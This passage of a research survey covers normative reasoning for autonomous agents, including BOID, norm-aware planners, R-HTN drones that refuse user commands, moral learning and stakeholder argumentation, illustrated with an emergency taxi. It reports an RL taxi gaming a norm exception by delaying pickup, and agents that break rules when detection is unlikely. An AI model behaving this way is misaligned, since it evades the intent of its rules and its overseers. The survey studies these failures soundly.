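3. applies one rule of the next kind in its order, with the same proviso,
4. returns to its beliefs to work out what follows, and moves on to another kind only when no rule of the current kind applies, and
5. stops when no rule of any kind applies, and passes the result to a planner.

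Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first. If desires came before beliefs, an agent that wanted a long holiday would conclude that it was having one, even though it believed it couldn't get time off work. Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if the reverse is true. An agent is stable if its intentions come before both.

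In one example, you intend to go to a conference, have an obligation not to spend too much on it, and would like a good hotel. The secretary has already booked an expensive flight, so you can stay within budget only by taking a cheap hotel. The table compares a social agent, with the order BIOD, and a selfish agent, with the order BIDO.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
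| Belief | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intention | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next rule in the order | Obligation: do not overspend | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Belief that follows | The hotel has to be cheap | The trip will cost too much |
| Rule that no longer applies | Desire: stay in a good hotel | Obligation: do not overspend |

The agents have the same rules and information, and differ only in the order in which they apply the rules. Broersen and colleagues do not list the selfish agent's belief that the trip will cost too much among the rules, but without it nothing would contradict the obligation. The selfish agent would then apply the obligation too and set out to stay in a good hotel without overspending, which is impossible. BOID applies rules only from condition to conclusion, so a designer has to state both that a tight budget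 means a cheap hotel and that a good hotel breaks the budget.

Ordering whole kinds of motive is much cruder than ranking individual norms. A social taxi never breaks the speed limit to satisfy a desire, even a desire to save a life. It speeds for a heart-attack patient only if its designer has also listed the duty of care as an obligation and ranked it above the limit. A selfish taxi speeds to satisfy any desire, even a desire to save a minute. The labels can also mislead, since a taxi that speeds only to save a stranger's life counts as selfish.

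A stable agent keeps its intentions when it learns of a new obligation, unless something makes it reconsider. If it intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema. This saves it from reopening every decision, but a stable taxi that intended to drive at 80 km/h would also ignore a new obligation to slow down for a fire engine. Beliefs override intentions, so the taxi would stop if it found the road blocked. But learning that its patient was only asleep and that there was no emergency would not slow it down unless its designer had made the intention depend on the emergency.

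BOID in this form closely resembles Greedy, the procedure by which Corporal O'Reilly was to turn the heating on and keep the window shut. Both accept one rule before working out what later rules will require. Broersen and colleagues discuss a case in which Al has obligations to do incompatible tasks for Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's. Even if Bob's task is trivial, Al should consider the duty to tell Bob before he chooses which task to drop, because Bob will think him unreliable if he neglects it. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues suggest selecting at random or taking the set that satisfies more desires, among other methods, and admit that all of them have drawbacks.

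*BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes the original BOID design as a way of arriving at goals that a standard planner can pursue. The design can therefore give the taxi the goal of getting its patient to hospital by three, but the need to speed or use up the battery reserve becomes clear only during planning.

### Why agents fulfil or violate obligations

Agents obey for different reasons, but BOID treats every obligation as the same kind of motive. Boella and Van der Torre (2004), in *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, classify the reasons by how complex an agent must be to have them. The simplest agents have only motivations. Agents in the next class also have abilities, which may be limited, and those in the class after that also have beliefs. Agents in the last class can also act to observe their surroundings.

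In *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2007) describe three motives for fulfilling an obligation. An agent may dislike the sanction. It may dislike violating norms, whether or not a sanction follows. Or it may do what the norm requires even if doing otherwise would not count as a violation, like a taxi that keeps to 50 where the police ignore anything below 55. If enforcement stopped, only the first motive would disappear.

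They also describe several reasons for violating one:

- The agent prefers the violation even with its sanction, like drivers who enjoy speeding and don't care about tickets. The authorities can raise the sanction, but this has no effect on an agent that already faces the worst one. The jurist Cesare Beccaria made a similar argument against the death penalty, which makes the sanctions for other crimes irrelevant.
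- A conflicting desire or obligation matters more to it. A record company in a file-sharing network, for instance, would rather not share its music.
- It expects that nobody will treat its behaviour as a violation or impose a sanction.
- It cannot comply. An agent may have an obligation to offer disk space to other users when it has none left.

Inability can also create conflicts between norms that don't contradict each other. An agent may lack the resources to meet all its obligations, or meeting one may make it impossible to meet another. For example, if the taxi with the low battery must also arrive by three, it could obey either the speed limit or the rule about the reserve, but not both.

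An agent that can observe its surroundings may also be able to find out more before it decides. A taxi's plans should therefore include calling the remote assistant about a silent passenger.

### Checking a plan against the norms

A planner is a program that searches for sequences of actions that lead from the present situation to a goal. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) extend a standard planner to handle several goals, which may be incompatible, and norms, which a plan may violate. Each action takes time. Its conditions must hold throughout, and its effects occur when it ends.

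The example is a program that advises rescuers after an earthquake. One goal, worth 25, is to run a hospital, which requires medics, medicine and water. The other, worth 18, is to set up a camp for survivors, which requires a secure area and a shelter. The example also has two norms, each with five parts.

| Part of the norm | Shelter norm | Water norm |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation |
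| Action that triggers it | Detecting a shock | Detecting poison in the water |
| Action it concerns | Building a shelter | Stopping the water supply |
| Deadline | 3 time units | 2 time units |
| Penalty | 5 | 10 |

To check a plan, the program finds every action that triggers a norm and calculates when the resulting obligation or prohibition begins and ends. Suppose the rescuers start detecting a shock at time 3 and finish one time unit later. The ban on building a shelter then begins at time 4 and ends at time 7. A plan that starts building at time 5 violates the ban, while one that starts at time 7 complies. If the rescuers detect another shock, a new ban begins, and the program checks the plan against both bans.

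The designer must also decide whether a norm concerns starting an action or finishing it. Blocking a road has no effect until the block is complete, so an obligation to block one within five time units should require the agent to finish in that time. The shelter ban works better if it applies to starting construction. A shelter takes four time units to build and the ban lasts three, so no plan could violate a ban that covered only shelters the rescuers both started and finished during it.

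Whether two norms conflict can also depend on timing. In an earlier version of the model, from *Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning* by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, an obligation and a prohibition on the same action conflict only if the prohibition lasts for the whole time in which the agent could meet the obligation. Suppose a taxi must report a passenger's illness within five minutes but must not transmit in a tunnel. The norms conflict if the taxi will be in the tunnel for the next ten minutes, but if it will be out in two, it can obey both by waiting.

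### Scoring plans by their goals and violations

The program scores a plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates. The program finds three plans for the rescuers.

| Goals achieved | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

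The program recommends the third plan, which achieves both goals by building the shelter when no ban is in force. If no such plan existed, it would recommend the second, because the camp is worth 18 and the penalties for the two violations total only 10. If each penalty were more than 9, it would recommend giving up the camp.

The same method applies to the taxi with the low battery. Suppose arriving by three is worth 100 and arriving late is worth 40, with penalties of 20 for speeding and 5 for using up the reserve. Charging and then speeding scores 80, obeying both norms scores 40, and driving at 50 without charging scores 95. The taxi should therefore break the rule about the reserve, an option that would have been left out if the only decision were whether to speed.

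In the earlier version, Shams and colleagues use preferences instead of scores. The agent prefers one plan to another if both achieve the same goals and the first violates only some of the norms that the second violates. This rule can't compare a plan that breaks the speed limit with one that uses up the reserve. The agent must then rely on its preferences among particular goals and norms, and if these are incomplete, it may have several best plans or none.

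Scoring always produces an answer, but the quality of that answer depends on what the designer has chosen to count. A taxi that speeds through every junction gets the same penalty for speeding as one that slows down there, so it scores just as well unless another norm or goal covers the danger at junctions. A single total also identifies a best plan without showing which others are permissible, because it doesn't separate justifying weight from requiring weight.

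In the rescue model, a plan can avoid the obligation to stop the water supply by never testing the water, because detecting poison is one of the program's own actions and neither goal requires it. This would cause trouble in a real emergency. Optimization has the same weakness. A separate obligation to test the water would fix this.

The model also counts a goal as achieved if its requirements all hold at any one moment. A plan could have medics, medicine and water in place for one time unit, then cut off the water, and still earn all 25 points for the hospital. Shams and colleagues see an advantage in this rule, because it lets the agent achieve incompatible goals at different times. The rule is reasonable for a goal such as delivering a parcel, but not for a hospital, which has to stay open.

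Every plan must also achieve at least one goal, so doing nothing is never an option. If the only available plan gained 5 for its goal and lost 20 in penalties, the program would select it as optimal with a score of −15. A designer can fix this by adding an option to abandon all the goals, scored as zero minus the penalties for any norms this would violate.

### The chance of being caught

In the rescue model, the agent pays the full penalty for every violation. In practice, it may escape detection. Suppose violating a norm earns an agent 10, obeying it earns 5, and the sanction is 20. If the sanction is certain, violating is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent obeys. If the chance of detection is p, violating is worth 10 − 20p on average. The agent does better by violating when

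10 − 20p > 5, which means p < 0.25.

This agent weighs the sanction against what it would gain from a violation, but gives the norm itself no weight. If detection is impossible, it will violate the norm for any gain. Slavkovik and colleagues call this kind of violation direct disobedience, in which the agent's decision depends on a low chance of being observed.

The designer can make the norm itself a reason to obey by having the agent subtract an amount b from the value of violating it, whether or not anyone finds out. The agent then violates the norm only if 10 − b − 20p > 5, which means p < (5 − b)/20.

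| Cost of the breach itself (b) | The agent violates if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.25 |
| 2 | Below 0.15 |
| 4 | Below 0.05 |
| 5 or more | Never |

The agent gains 5 by violating the norm, so once b reaches 5, the agent obeys even if it could not be caught. When b is smaller, the norm still gives the agent a reason to obey, but the chance of detection also affects what it does.

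An agent with a breach cost can still break a rule when the violation is justified. Suppose that speeding with a heart-attack patient is worth 100, driving at 50 is worth 5, and the breach cost b is 20. Speeding is then worth 80 − 20p, where p is the probability of a fine. Even if a fine is certain, speeding is worth 60, so the taxi speeds whether or not there is a camera. This fits Slavkovik and colleagues' account of justified cases, in which the decision doesn't depend on being observed.

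However, ignoring cameras doesn't prove that an agent has a good reason to speed. If an agent with no breach cost gains 30 by speeding for fun, even a guaranteed fine leaves it with 10, which is more than the 5 it gets by obeying, so it speeds everywhere, like the drivers who don't care about tickets. The agent's behavior is more revealing when the gain is small and nobody can detect the violation. An agent that considers only the sanction will then speed to save one second, while an agent with a substantial breach cost will not.

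The breach cost also affects how severe sanctions must be. If the chance of detection is 5%, a sanction must reach 100 to deter the agent with no breach cost, because 5/0.05 = 100. For an agent with a breach cost of 4, a sanction of 20 is enough. An institution that relies on sanctions alone must therefore either watch agents closely or very harshly punish the few it catches.

The penalties in the rescue model could represent either sanctions or harm. Shams and colleagues define them as costs that apply when the agent violates a norm, which suggests sanctions, but also use them to compare the importance of norms and goals. A planner could reasonably multiply the 10 for leaving poisoned water running by the chance of detection if it is a fine, but not if it represents harm to people who drink the water, because the water is just as poisonous when nobody is checking. A designer should therefore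 give each norm separate figures for sanction and harm, and discount only the sanction.

### Refusing a command during a task

Complete plans soon go out of date if the surroundings keep changing. Shams and colleagues describe how an agent could make a new plan from wherever it was interrupted, but they did not implement this. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents a planner that checks for problems before each action, for agents that take commands from a user but also have standing directives, such as avoiding hazardous areas. The paper mentions earlier experiments in which people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them when airspace became restricted. A drone that could refuse to enter such airspace would not depend on its user's attention.

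The HTN in the name stands for hierarchical task network, a method of planning that breaks a task into simpler tasks until only basic actions are left. For example, "reach the brown square" becomes "move up one square, then reach the brown square". A directive in R-HTN is a test that the agent can apply to any situation to see whether the situation violates the directive. The agent takes the first task on its list and

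1. if the task is not a basic action, breaks it into simpler tasks and starts again,
2. if it is a basic action, checks whether the present situation violates a directive,
3. if not, predicts the result of the action and checks that too,
4. if it finds a violation in either check, calls a repair procedure, which changes the task list, and starts again with the new list, and
5. otherwise carries out the action, observes what has happened and goes on to the next task.

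Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare three agents. The Compliant agent ignores the directives and does what the user asked. The Nonadaptive agent stops when continuing would violate a directive and waits for a new command. The Adaptive agent changes its plan and keeps trying to reach the user's goal. If a car were running the light, a Nonadaptive guide dog would stay at the kerb until its handler gave another command, while an Adaptive one would wait for the car to pass and then cross.

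In the first test, a simulated user sent five drones to different destinations on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazardous zones. At each step, the zones could disappear and reappear elsewhere, with a probability set between 0 and 50%. When a zone was in the way, the Adaptive drone moved to the safe neighbouring square closest to its destination. The penalty was one point for an ordinary move and 20 for a move into, out of or within a zone. The table gives the averages over 100 runs for each setting.

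| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per run | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half as many as Compliant |

The Adaptive drones failed when a zone covered their destination or when they ran out of points on a detour. In this test, the drones that disobeyed were more useful to the user than the ones that obeyed. The scoring made this likely, because each drone started with 38 points and stopped when it had none left, so two moves in a hazardous zone were enough to end its trip. The directive therefore protected the user's goal, as the guide dog's refusal does. The test doesn't show how the agents would compare if following a directive helped someone else but harmed the user.

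In the second test, a game character collected gold for its player under a directive to avoid monsters. The Compliant character fought every monster in its way and died in more than half the games. The other two characters never died, and the Adaptive one collected the most gold. The Adaptive character abandoned the task if a monster was standing on the gold, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues considered appropriate.

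The agents that followed directives never violated one in either test, but the simulations made this easier. Actions always had the predicted result, hazards never appeared on top of an agent, and there was always a way round the hazardous zones, so looking one step ahead was enough. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would have to look further ahead if it couldn't retrace its steps, and that more research is needed on cases where the agent knows only the probability of a violation. They also propose letting the user override a refusal in future versions. An override would be useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, but it would also let an inattentive user send the drone into the hazard.

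R-HTN agents disobey their users but never choose to break a directive. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues concede that a designer could treat "avoid hazardous zones" as an ordinary safety constraint, and that a drone would rebel more genuinely if it entered a zone to avoid crashing. Similarly, if the speed limit were one of the emergency taxi's directives, an Adaptive taxi might look for a shorter route to the hospital and a Nonadaptive one might stop and wait for instructions, but neither would exceed 50. If the designer added a directive to get dying passengers to hospital as fast as possible, the two directives would conflict, and the present version of R-HTN would choose between them arbitrarily.

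## Setting the weights and priorities

Every method so far depends on inputs that someone must supply. The weighing taxi needed a weight of 20 for the speed limit and 100 for a heart attack, Horty's default logic needed a ranking of the rules, and Hal needed an ordering of life and freedom. A designer who sets these by hand will have to guess many of them. The alternatives are to rank rules by general principles, follow past decisions, let a judge correct the agent while it learns, estimate weights from solved cases, or let the people with a stake in a norm argue about when it applies.

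### Higher, later and more specific rules

Lawyers have long used three principles to rank conflicting rules. A rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a more specific rule overrides a more general one. An agent can apply these principles without weighing anything, as long as it knows who issued each rule, when, and which cases the rule covers.

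Horty uses a legal example to show that the principles can disagree. Smith has a security interest in a ship, meaning a lender's claim on the ship if the borrower doesn't pay. He wants to "perfect" the interest (make it effective against other creditors). He has taken possession of the ship but has not filed the necessary documents. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act also requires him to file. The Code is the later law, but the Act has higher authority because it is federal law and the Code is state law.

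Horty treats the principles themselves as default rules about priority, like the rules that reversed the taxi's ranking in fog. If neither principle outranks the other, there are two proper scenarios, and Smith has perfected his interest in only one of them. If authority outranks recency, the Act prevails and he has not perfected it. If recency outranks authority, the Code prevails and he has. Somebody must therefore rank the principles, but doing this once settles every conflict of the same kind. (Specificity also favours the Act, since ships are one kind of goods. But Horty's priorities don't add up, so two principles on the same side can't outvote one that ranks above both.)

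The principles do little to settle the emergency taxi case. Suppose the council set the 50 km/h limit last year, and an older national law requires operators to protect their passengers' lives. Authority favours the national law, but recency favours the limit. Specificity favours neither, because the limit also covers trips with healthy passengers and the national law also covers emergencies outside the zone. The principles also apply only to rules that have an author and a date, so they can't rank the speed limit against a daughter's wish to reach her dying mother.

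### Following past decisions

Courts also create priorities when they decide cases. In Horty's account of precedent, a decision includes the reason that justified it. That reason then outranks all the losing side's reasons in that case, both separately and together. Later decisions must keep the whole set of rankings consistent.

Suppose a review board examines a trip on which a taxi broke the speed limit. The taxi had two reasons to speed: the passenger was having a heart attack, and she had begged it to hurry. It also had two reasons not to: the limit was in force, and the route passed a school. The board decides that the heart attack justified speeding. This decision ranks a heart attack above the limit and the school combined. The ranking doesn't depend on the passenger's plea, because the board did not rely on it.

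On the next trip, an unconscious passenger is having a heart attack, the speed limit is in force and there is no school. The taxi must speed, because the only reason against speeding was already outweighed in the first case. On a third trip, a passenger has a heart attack in fog. Fog is a new reason against speeding, so the precedent doesn't settle the matter, and the taxi may speed or obey. But if it obeys, it must include the fog in its justification, which lawyers call distinguishing a case. Citing only the speed limit would rank the limit above a heart attack, which contradicts the board's decision.

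This method needs no numbers, and anyone can trace a priority back to the decision that created it. One drawback is that the order of decisions matters. If the board first decides that the taxi should obey in fog, later decisions must fit that one, even though the opposite decision would have been just as consistent at the time. Another is that the taxi can distinguish cases only by the facts someone chose to record. If its list of reasons doesn't include fog, it must treat the foggy trip like a clear one.

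### Correcting an agent while it learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) combines this technique with Horty's default logic, so that a person can correct the agent's reasons instead of adjusting its rewards. The method for updating those reasons draws on earlier work by Horty and Ilaria Canavotto.

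Their example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a river by a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The robot starts with no moral rules. At each step it

1. lists the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is drowning,
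2. works out the proper scenarios from its current rules and priorities, and picks one at random if there are several,
3. blocks every action that conflicts with the obligations in that scenario, and
4. chooses whichever remaining action best serves the delivery.

A "moral judge" watches the robot and, if it acts wrongly, tells it what it should have done and why, for example that it should have rescued someone because they were drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it acted on in that scenario.

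A taxi could learn the same way. Suppose its only rule is to keep to the limit in a 50 km/h zone, and it drives a heart-attack patient to hospital at 50. The judge tells it that it should have sped because of the heart attack. This single correction gives the taxi a new rule and ranks that rule above the speed limit.

A correction may also change more than the judge intended. If the taxi was also following its battery-reserve rule, the new rule now outranks that one too, although the judge never considered the battery. The new priority also applies in fog without any further decision, unlike a precedent. The judge can fix this by telling the taxi that it should have kept to 50 because of the fog, which adds a third rule at the top of the ranking. But if the judge gives the speed limit as the reason, the limit and the heart attack each outrank the other, which makes the ranking contradictory.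 Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

They did not test the design, but Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The robot in this version has separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people from drowning and predicting when it would push someone off a bridge. A programmed judge taught it to rescue people, to avoid pushing them, and to put rescue first if it couldn't do both. Dargasz defends this priority by pointing out that the judge has no information about how long a drowning person can last or whether a collision will knock someone off the bridge.

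In 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out the rescue every time. The two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and in each the robot pushed someone off the bridge, as its priorities required.

Dargasz compared it with a robot that learned from a single reward combining deliveries, rescues and pushes. The second robot also delivered every package, rescued the person in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and never pushed anyone. It had learned that there was enough time to wait for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where people would fall in and waited there, so it made more rescues.

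Dargasz sees this as overfitting, because the second robot relied on details of the simulation that wouldn't hold elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of waiting at the danger spot. But the comparison also shows a weakness of strict priority, since the first robot pushed people into the water when a short wait would have kept everyone safe.

The weakness is clearer in a version with random outcomes. Each run began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in.

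| Chance of drowning at each step | Runs with a rescue, out of 1,000 | Runs with a push, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot behaved the same way throughout because its rules refer to facts, not probabilities. Dargasz considers this an advantage when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a change that shouldn't reverse anyone's priorities. But at 30%, the robot pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz accepts that a judge might reasonably want a different priority at that level, and that the present design has no straightforward way to express one.

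A robot with the right priorities can still act badly. When Dargasz moved the danger spot, the robot carried out a rescue in only 99 of the 396 runs that called for one, because its rescue network kept steering it to the old place. Retraining that network solved the problem without changing the rules or priorities. The robot with the combined reward needed complete retraining and a new weight for its moral rewards relative to the delivery. On one map, the smallest weight that guaranteed good behaviour was 0.53 if the robot always started in the same place and 3.56 if it could start anywhere. Such a weight is a poor measure of how much a life matters, because it depends on where the robot starts.

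The method also needs a suitable judge. Dargasz argues that no individual or group should be able to use the robot to impose its moral convictions on everyone else, and that public opinion alone is not a good enough basis. Ethicists could help give the feedback, and the robot could start with rules that many ethical theories support.

### Estimating weights from solved cases

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) proposes a way to learn numerical weights for reasons. People supply cases with the correct verdicts, and a program searches for weights that reproduce those verdicts. An older system, GenEth, also learned from experts' verdicts on dilemmas, but it derived general principles about which considerations matter more.

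Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate their model of reasons with an example about a piece of cake. You promised your mother that you would eat it, but your hungry niece is looking at it. Your only options are to eat it or give it to her.

| Reason | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat it | Eating | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Eating | 2 |
| Your niece stole a toy today | Eating, because it counts against giving | 3 |
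| Your niece is hungry | Giving | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Giving | 2 |

If a reason against giving counts as a reason for eating, you should eat the cake, by 7 to 5. The model also covers facts that only change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. For instance, if your mother released you from the promise, its weight would drop to 0 and the two sides would tie at 5.

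Learning reverses this calculation: the program is given the verdicts and has to find the weights. Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with many candidate sets of weights, scores each by how well its verdicts match the correct ones, produces new candidates from the better ones, and repeats. Such a search can work with little data and little prior knowledge. It finds good solutions, but not necessarily the best one.

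The result is easier to understand than an ordinary neural network, because each number belongs to a reason a person can recognise. However, people must first identify the reasons, and the estimates can only be as good as the verdicts. If the people who label the cases consistently undervalue pedestrians, the program will too.

The choice of scale also affects what the program can learn. The simplest model Alcaraz and colleagues describe uses a single scale, which allows either option only when the reasons on both sides weigh exactly the same. For example, the labellers might say that the taxi may either speed or obey the limit when a daughter wants to reach her dying mother. If the speed limit weighs 20, the program must then give her wish a weight of exactly 20. The dual scale avoids this, but the program would have to estimate twice as many numbers. In a doctoral thesis, Streit tests a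 learning agent based on this approach for both robustness and accuracy.

### Letting stakeholders argue about each norm

The methods described so far assume that a single authority gives the verdicts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) instead gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a program that contains the stakeholder's arguments about when a norm applies. The reinforcement learner corresponds to Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and the avatars correspond to Jiminy Cricket, who advises him on right and wrong.

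In Alcaraz's main example, the stakeholders of a self-driving taxi are the taxi company and the police. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception. The police avatar replies that the exception doesn't hold if there is a car park with free spaces nearby. After each action, the program

1. finds which arguments the present facts support,
2. combines the avatars' arguments about each norm into one framework and computes its grounded set, and
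3. records a violation if the norm is in that set and the taxi hasn't complied with it.

The taxi learns to predict how much reward and how many violations will follow each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
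| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50. Alcaraz keeps rewards and violations separate because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. After two million learning steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. In a second version, which no longer deducted points for time spent without a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5. In a third, a simulated human sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to comply. In a fourth, a variant that tolerated one expected violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more.

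The second version also produced an unwelcome result. The speed limit did not apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, which represented a customer running late. The taxi therefore waited until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast. It violated no norm, but it had created the lateness that excused its speed, like the woman who left her coffee machine on. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes separate methods to reduce it.

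Debate among stakeholders still requires priorities. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle whether a norm applies, the program treats it as not applying. For example, if the company argues that the road is clear enough for speeding, the police argue that it isn't, and neither outranks the other, the taxi may speed. A cautious designer would want the speed limit to stay in force in a deadlock.

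The design also works only through exceptions. The emergency taxi can speed without a recorded violation if the company's avatar argues that a heart attack suspends the limit and nobody defeats the argument. Otherwise, speeding counts as a violation, and the strict version will not speed if it expects obeying to lead to fewer violations. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who has an avatar. In the example, pedestrians have none and must rely on the police to represent them.

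Writing these arguments by hand takes time and expertise, and ordinary users are unlikely to do it, so Alcaraz also offers an algorithm that extracts them from records of behaviour. But these records show what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. If most drivers in the data speed when they are late, the avatar may learn to treat lateness as an exception to the speed limit.

### Many rankings fit the same verdicts

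The table compares the five methods.

| Source of the ranking | What it needs | What it can get wrong | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed principles | The author, date and scope of each rule | The principles conflict or don't apply | Everything |
| Precedent | Decisions with stated reasons | An early mistake binds later cases, or the record omits a relevant fact | Every priority and the decision behind it |
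| Correction during learning | A consistent judge and a simulator | A correction changes too many priorities, or the agent carries out its duty badly | The rules and priorities, but not the networks |
| Estimated weights | A list of reasons and many solved cases | The verdicts are biased or cover too few kinds of case | The weights, but not a justification for each one |
| Stakeholder debate | Arguments from each stakeholder and a ranking of stakeholders | Someone has no avatar, or the agent exploits an exception | The arguments, but not what the agent has learned to do |

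The last four share a difficulty because many rankings can match every verdict the agent has learned from and still differ on new cases. Suppose a taxi has learned from three verdicts that it should speed for a heart attack but obey the speed limit for one late passenger and for a broken finger. Both sets of invented weights below fit those verdicts.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 20 | 20 |
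| Heart attack | 100 | 25 |
| One late passenger | 5 | 15 |
| Broken finger | 6 | 6 |
| **New case: two late passengers** | 10 against 20, so obey | 30 against 20, so speed |
| **New case: a heart attack in fog, which doubles the weight of the limit** | 100 against 40, so speed | 25 against 40, so obey |

Both taxis would get a perfect score on the original cases. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because a verdict shows only which side is heavier, not by how much. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik regard the failure of moral behaviour to carry over to new environments as a major challenge for agents that learn from human feedback. They add that such an agent can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward.

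A designer can rule out more rankings when the judge gives reasons as well as verdicts. A judge who says that the taxi should have obeyed because of the fog excludes many rankings that "it should have obeyed" would leave open. A designer who finds two sets of weights that fit the known verdicts can also ask the judge about a case where the two sets lead to different decisions. One answer about two late passengers would eliminate one of the sets in the table.

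Some cases will remain unsettled however many questions the judge answers. A system based on precedent can identify these cases because none of its rankings apply to them. A taxi with a single set of weights produces an answer every time, even when its training didn't settle the case. Its designer could instead give it several sets of weights that each fit the training, and have it call the remote assistant when the sets give different answers.

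## Explaining the choice and having it judged

Suppose the emergency taxi drove at 80 km/h through a 50 km/h zone, a camera recorded it, and the authorities ask why. The answer may affect whether they fine the taxi and whether they change the rule.

### Justifications, excuses and arguments for reform

The philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) illustrated the difference between a justification and an excuse with someone who drops a tea tray. If they say that an emotional storm was about to break out, they are giving a justification, because they accept responsibility but deny that dropping the tray was bad. If they say that there was a wasp, they are giving an excuse, because they admit that it was bad but don't accept full responsibility. Similarly, a taxi that sped because a passenger was having a heart attack has a justification, and one that sped because its map showed the wrong limit has an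 excuse. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that both clear the agent of blame, but that it has been hard to agree on exactly how they differ.

Slavkovik and colleagues cite a list of five common "excuses", some of which are really something else: the agent didn't know something, it couldn't comply, it gave priority to a conflicting norm, it thought the norm didn't cover its case, or everyone else does the same. An agent that gave priority to another norm is usually defending its choice, so its argument is a justification. An agent that thought the norm didn't cover its case may be denying that it violated the norm. The fact that everyone speeds doesn't show that a taxi couldn't have kept to the limit.

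The activist who posts banned health images to protest against the ban needs another kind of argument, namely that the rule should change. She has no excuse, because she could have complied, and she isn't asking the platform to waive her punishment, which is what Slavkovik and colleagues think a justification is for. They call her kind of argument an "explanation", but this report calls it a "reform argument" because "explanation" also has a broader sense. In *What should I do and why?*, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2023) use the word for an account of how a system reached a decision, which they distinguish from a justification of the decision. "The taxi sped because its owner likes speed" may be a complete explanation in this sense, but it doesn't justify the speeding.

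### Answering questions about a plan

An agent can explain its choice more reliably by building the explanation from the arguments that determined the choice than by having a separate program write a plausible defence afterwards. Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* (2016), build explanations this way for an agent that chooses between plans.

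The example is an office worker who wants to go on strike, submit a report and earn a certificate. The worker can't both strike and submit the report, because submitting it means going to the office. Only two of the example's four norms are needed to follow the explanation: anyone who takes company funding must attend a meeting, and anyone who takes a theory test must attend an interview. The meeting and the interview clash, and the worker ranks the interview higher.

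The program creates one argument for the plan, one for each goal and one for each norm that the plan triggers. If the plan misses a goal or violates a norm, the argument for that goal or norm attacks the argument for the plan. Arguments for incompatible goals and norms also attack each other, but such an attack fails if the agent prefers the goal or norm under attack. A plan is justified if the agent can accept its argument together with others that defeat every attack on it.

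The explanation takes the form of a game between a defender and a questioner. Every question must attack something the defender has said, every answer must attack the latest question, and the questioner can't repeat a question. Suppose the plan is to strike and earn the certificate but skip the meeting:

1. The defender claims that the plan is justified.
2. The questioner asks why the plan doesn't include submitting the report.
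3. The defender answers that it includes the strike, which is incompatible with submitting the report.
4. The questioner asks why the plan violates the norm about the meeting.
5. The defender answers that it obeys the norm about the interview, which clashes with the meeting and matters more.

The plan misses one goal and violates one norm, and the questioner has now asked about both, so the defender wins. Shams and colleagues prove that the defender can always win if the plan is justified. The defender would lose with a plan that only submitted the report, because the questioner would ask why the plan didn't also include earning the certificate, and nothing in the plan conflicts with earning it.

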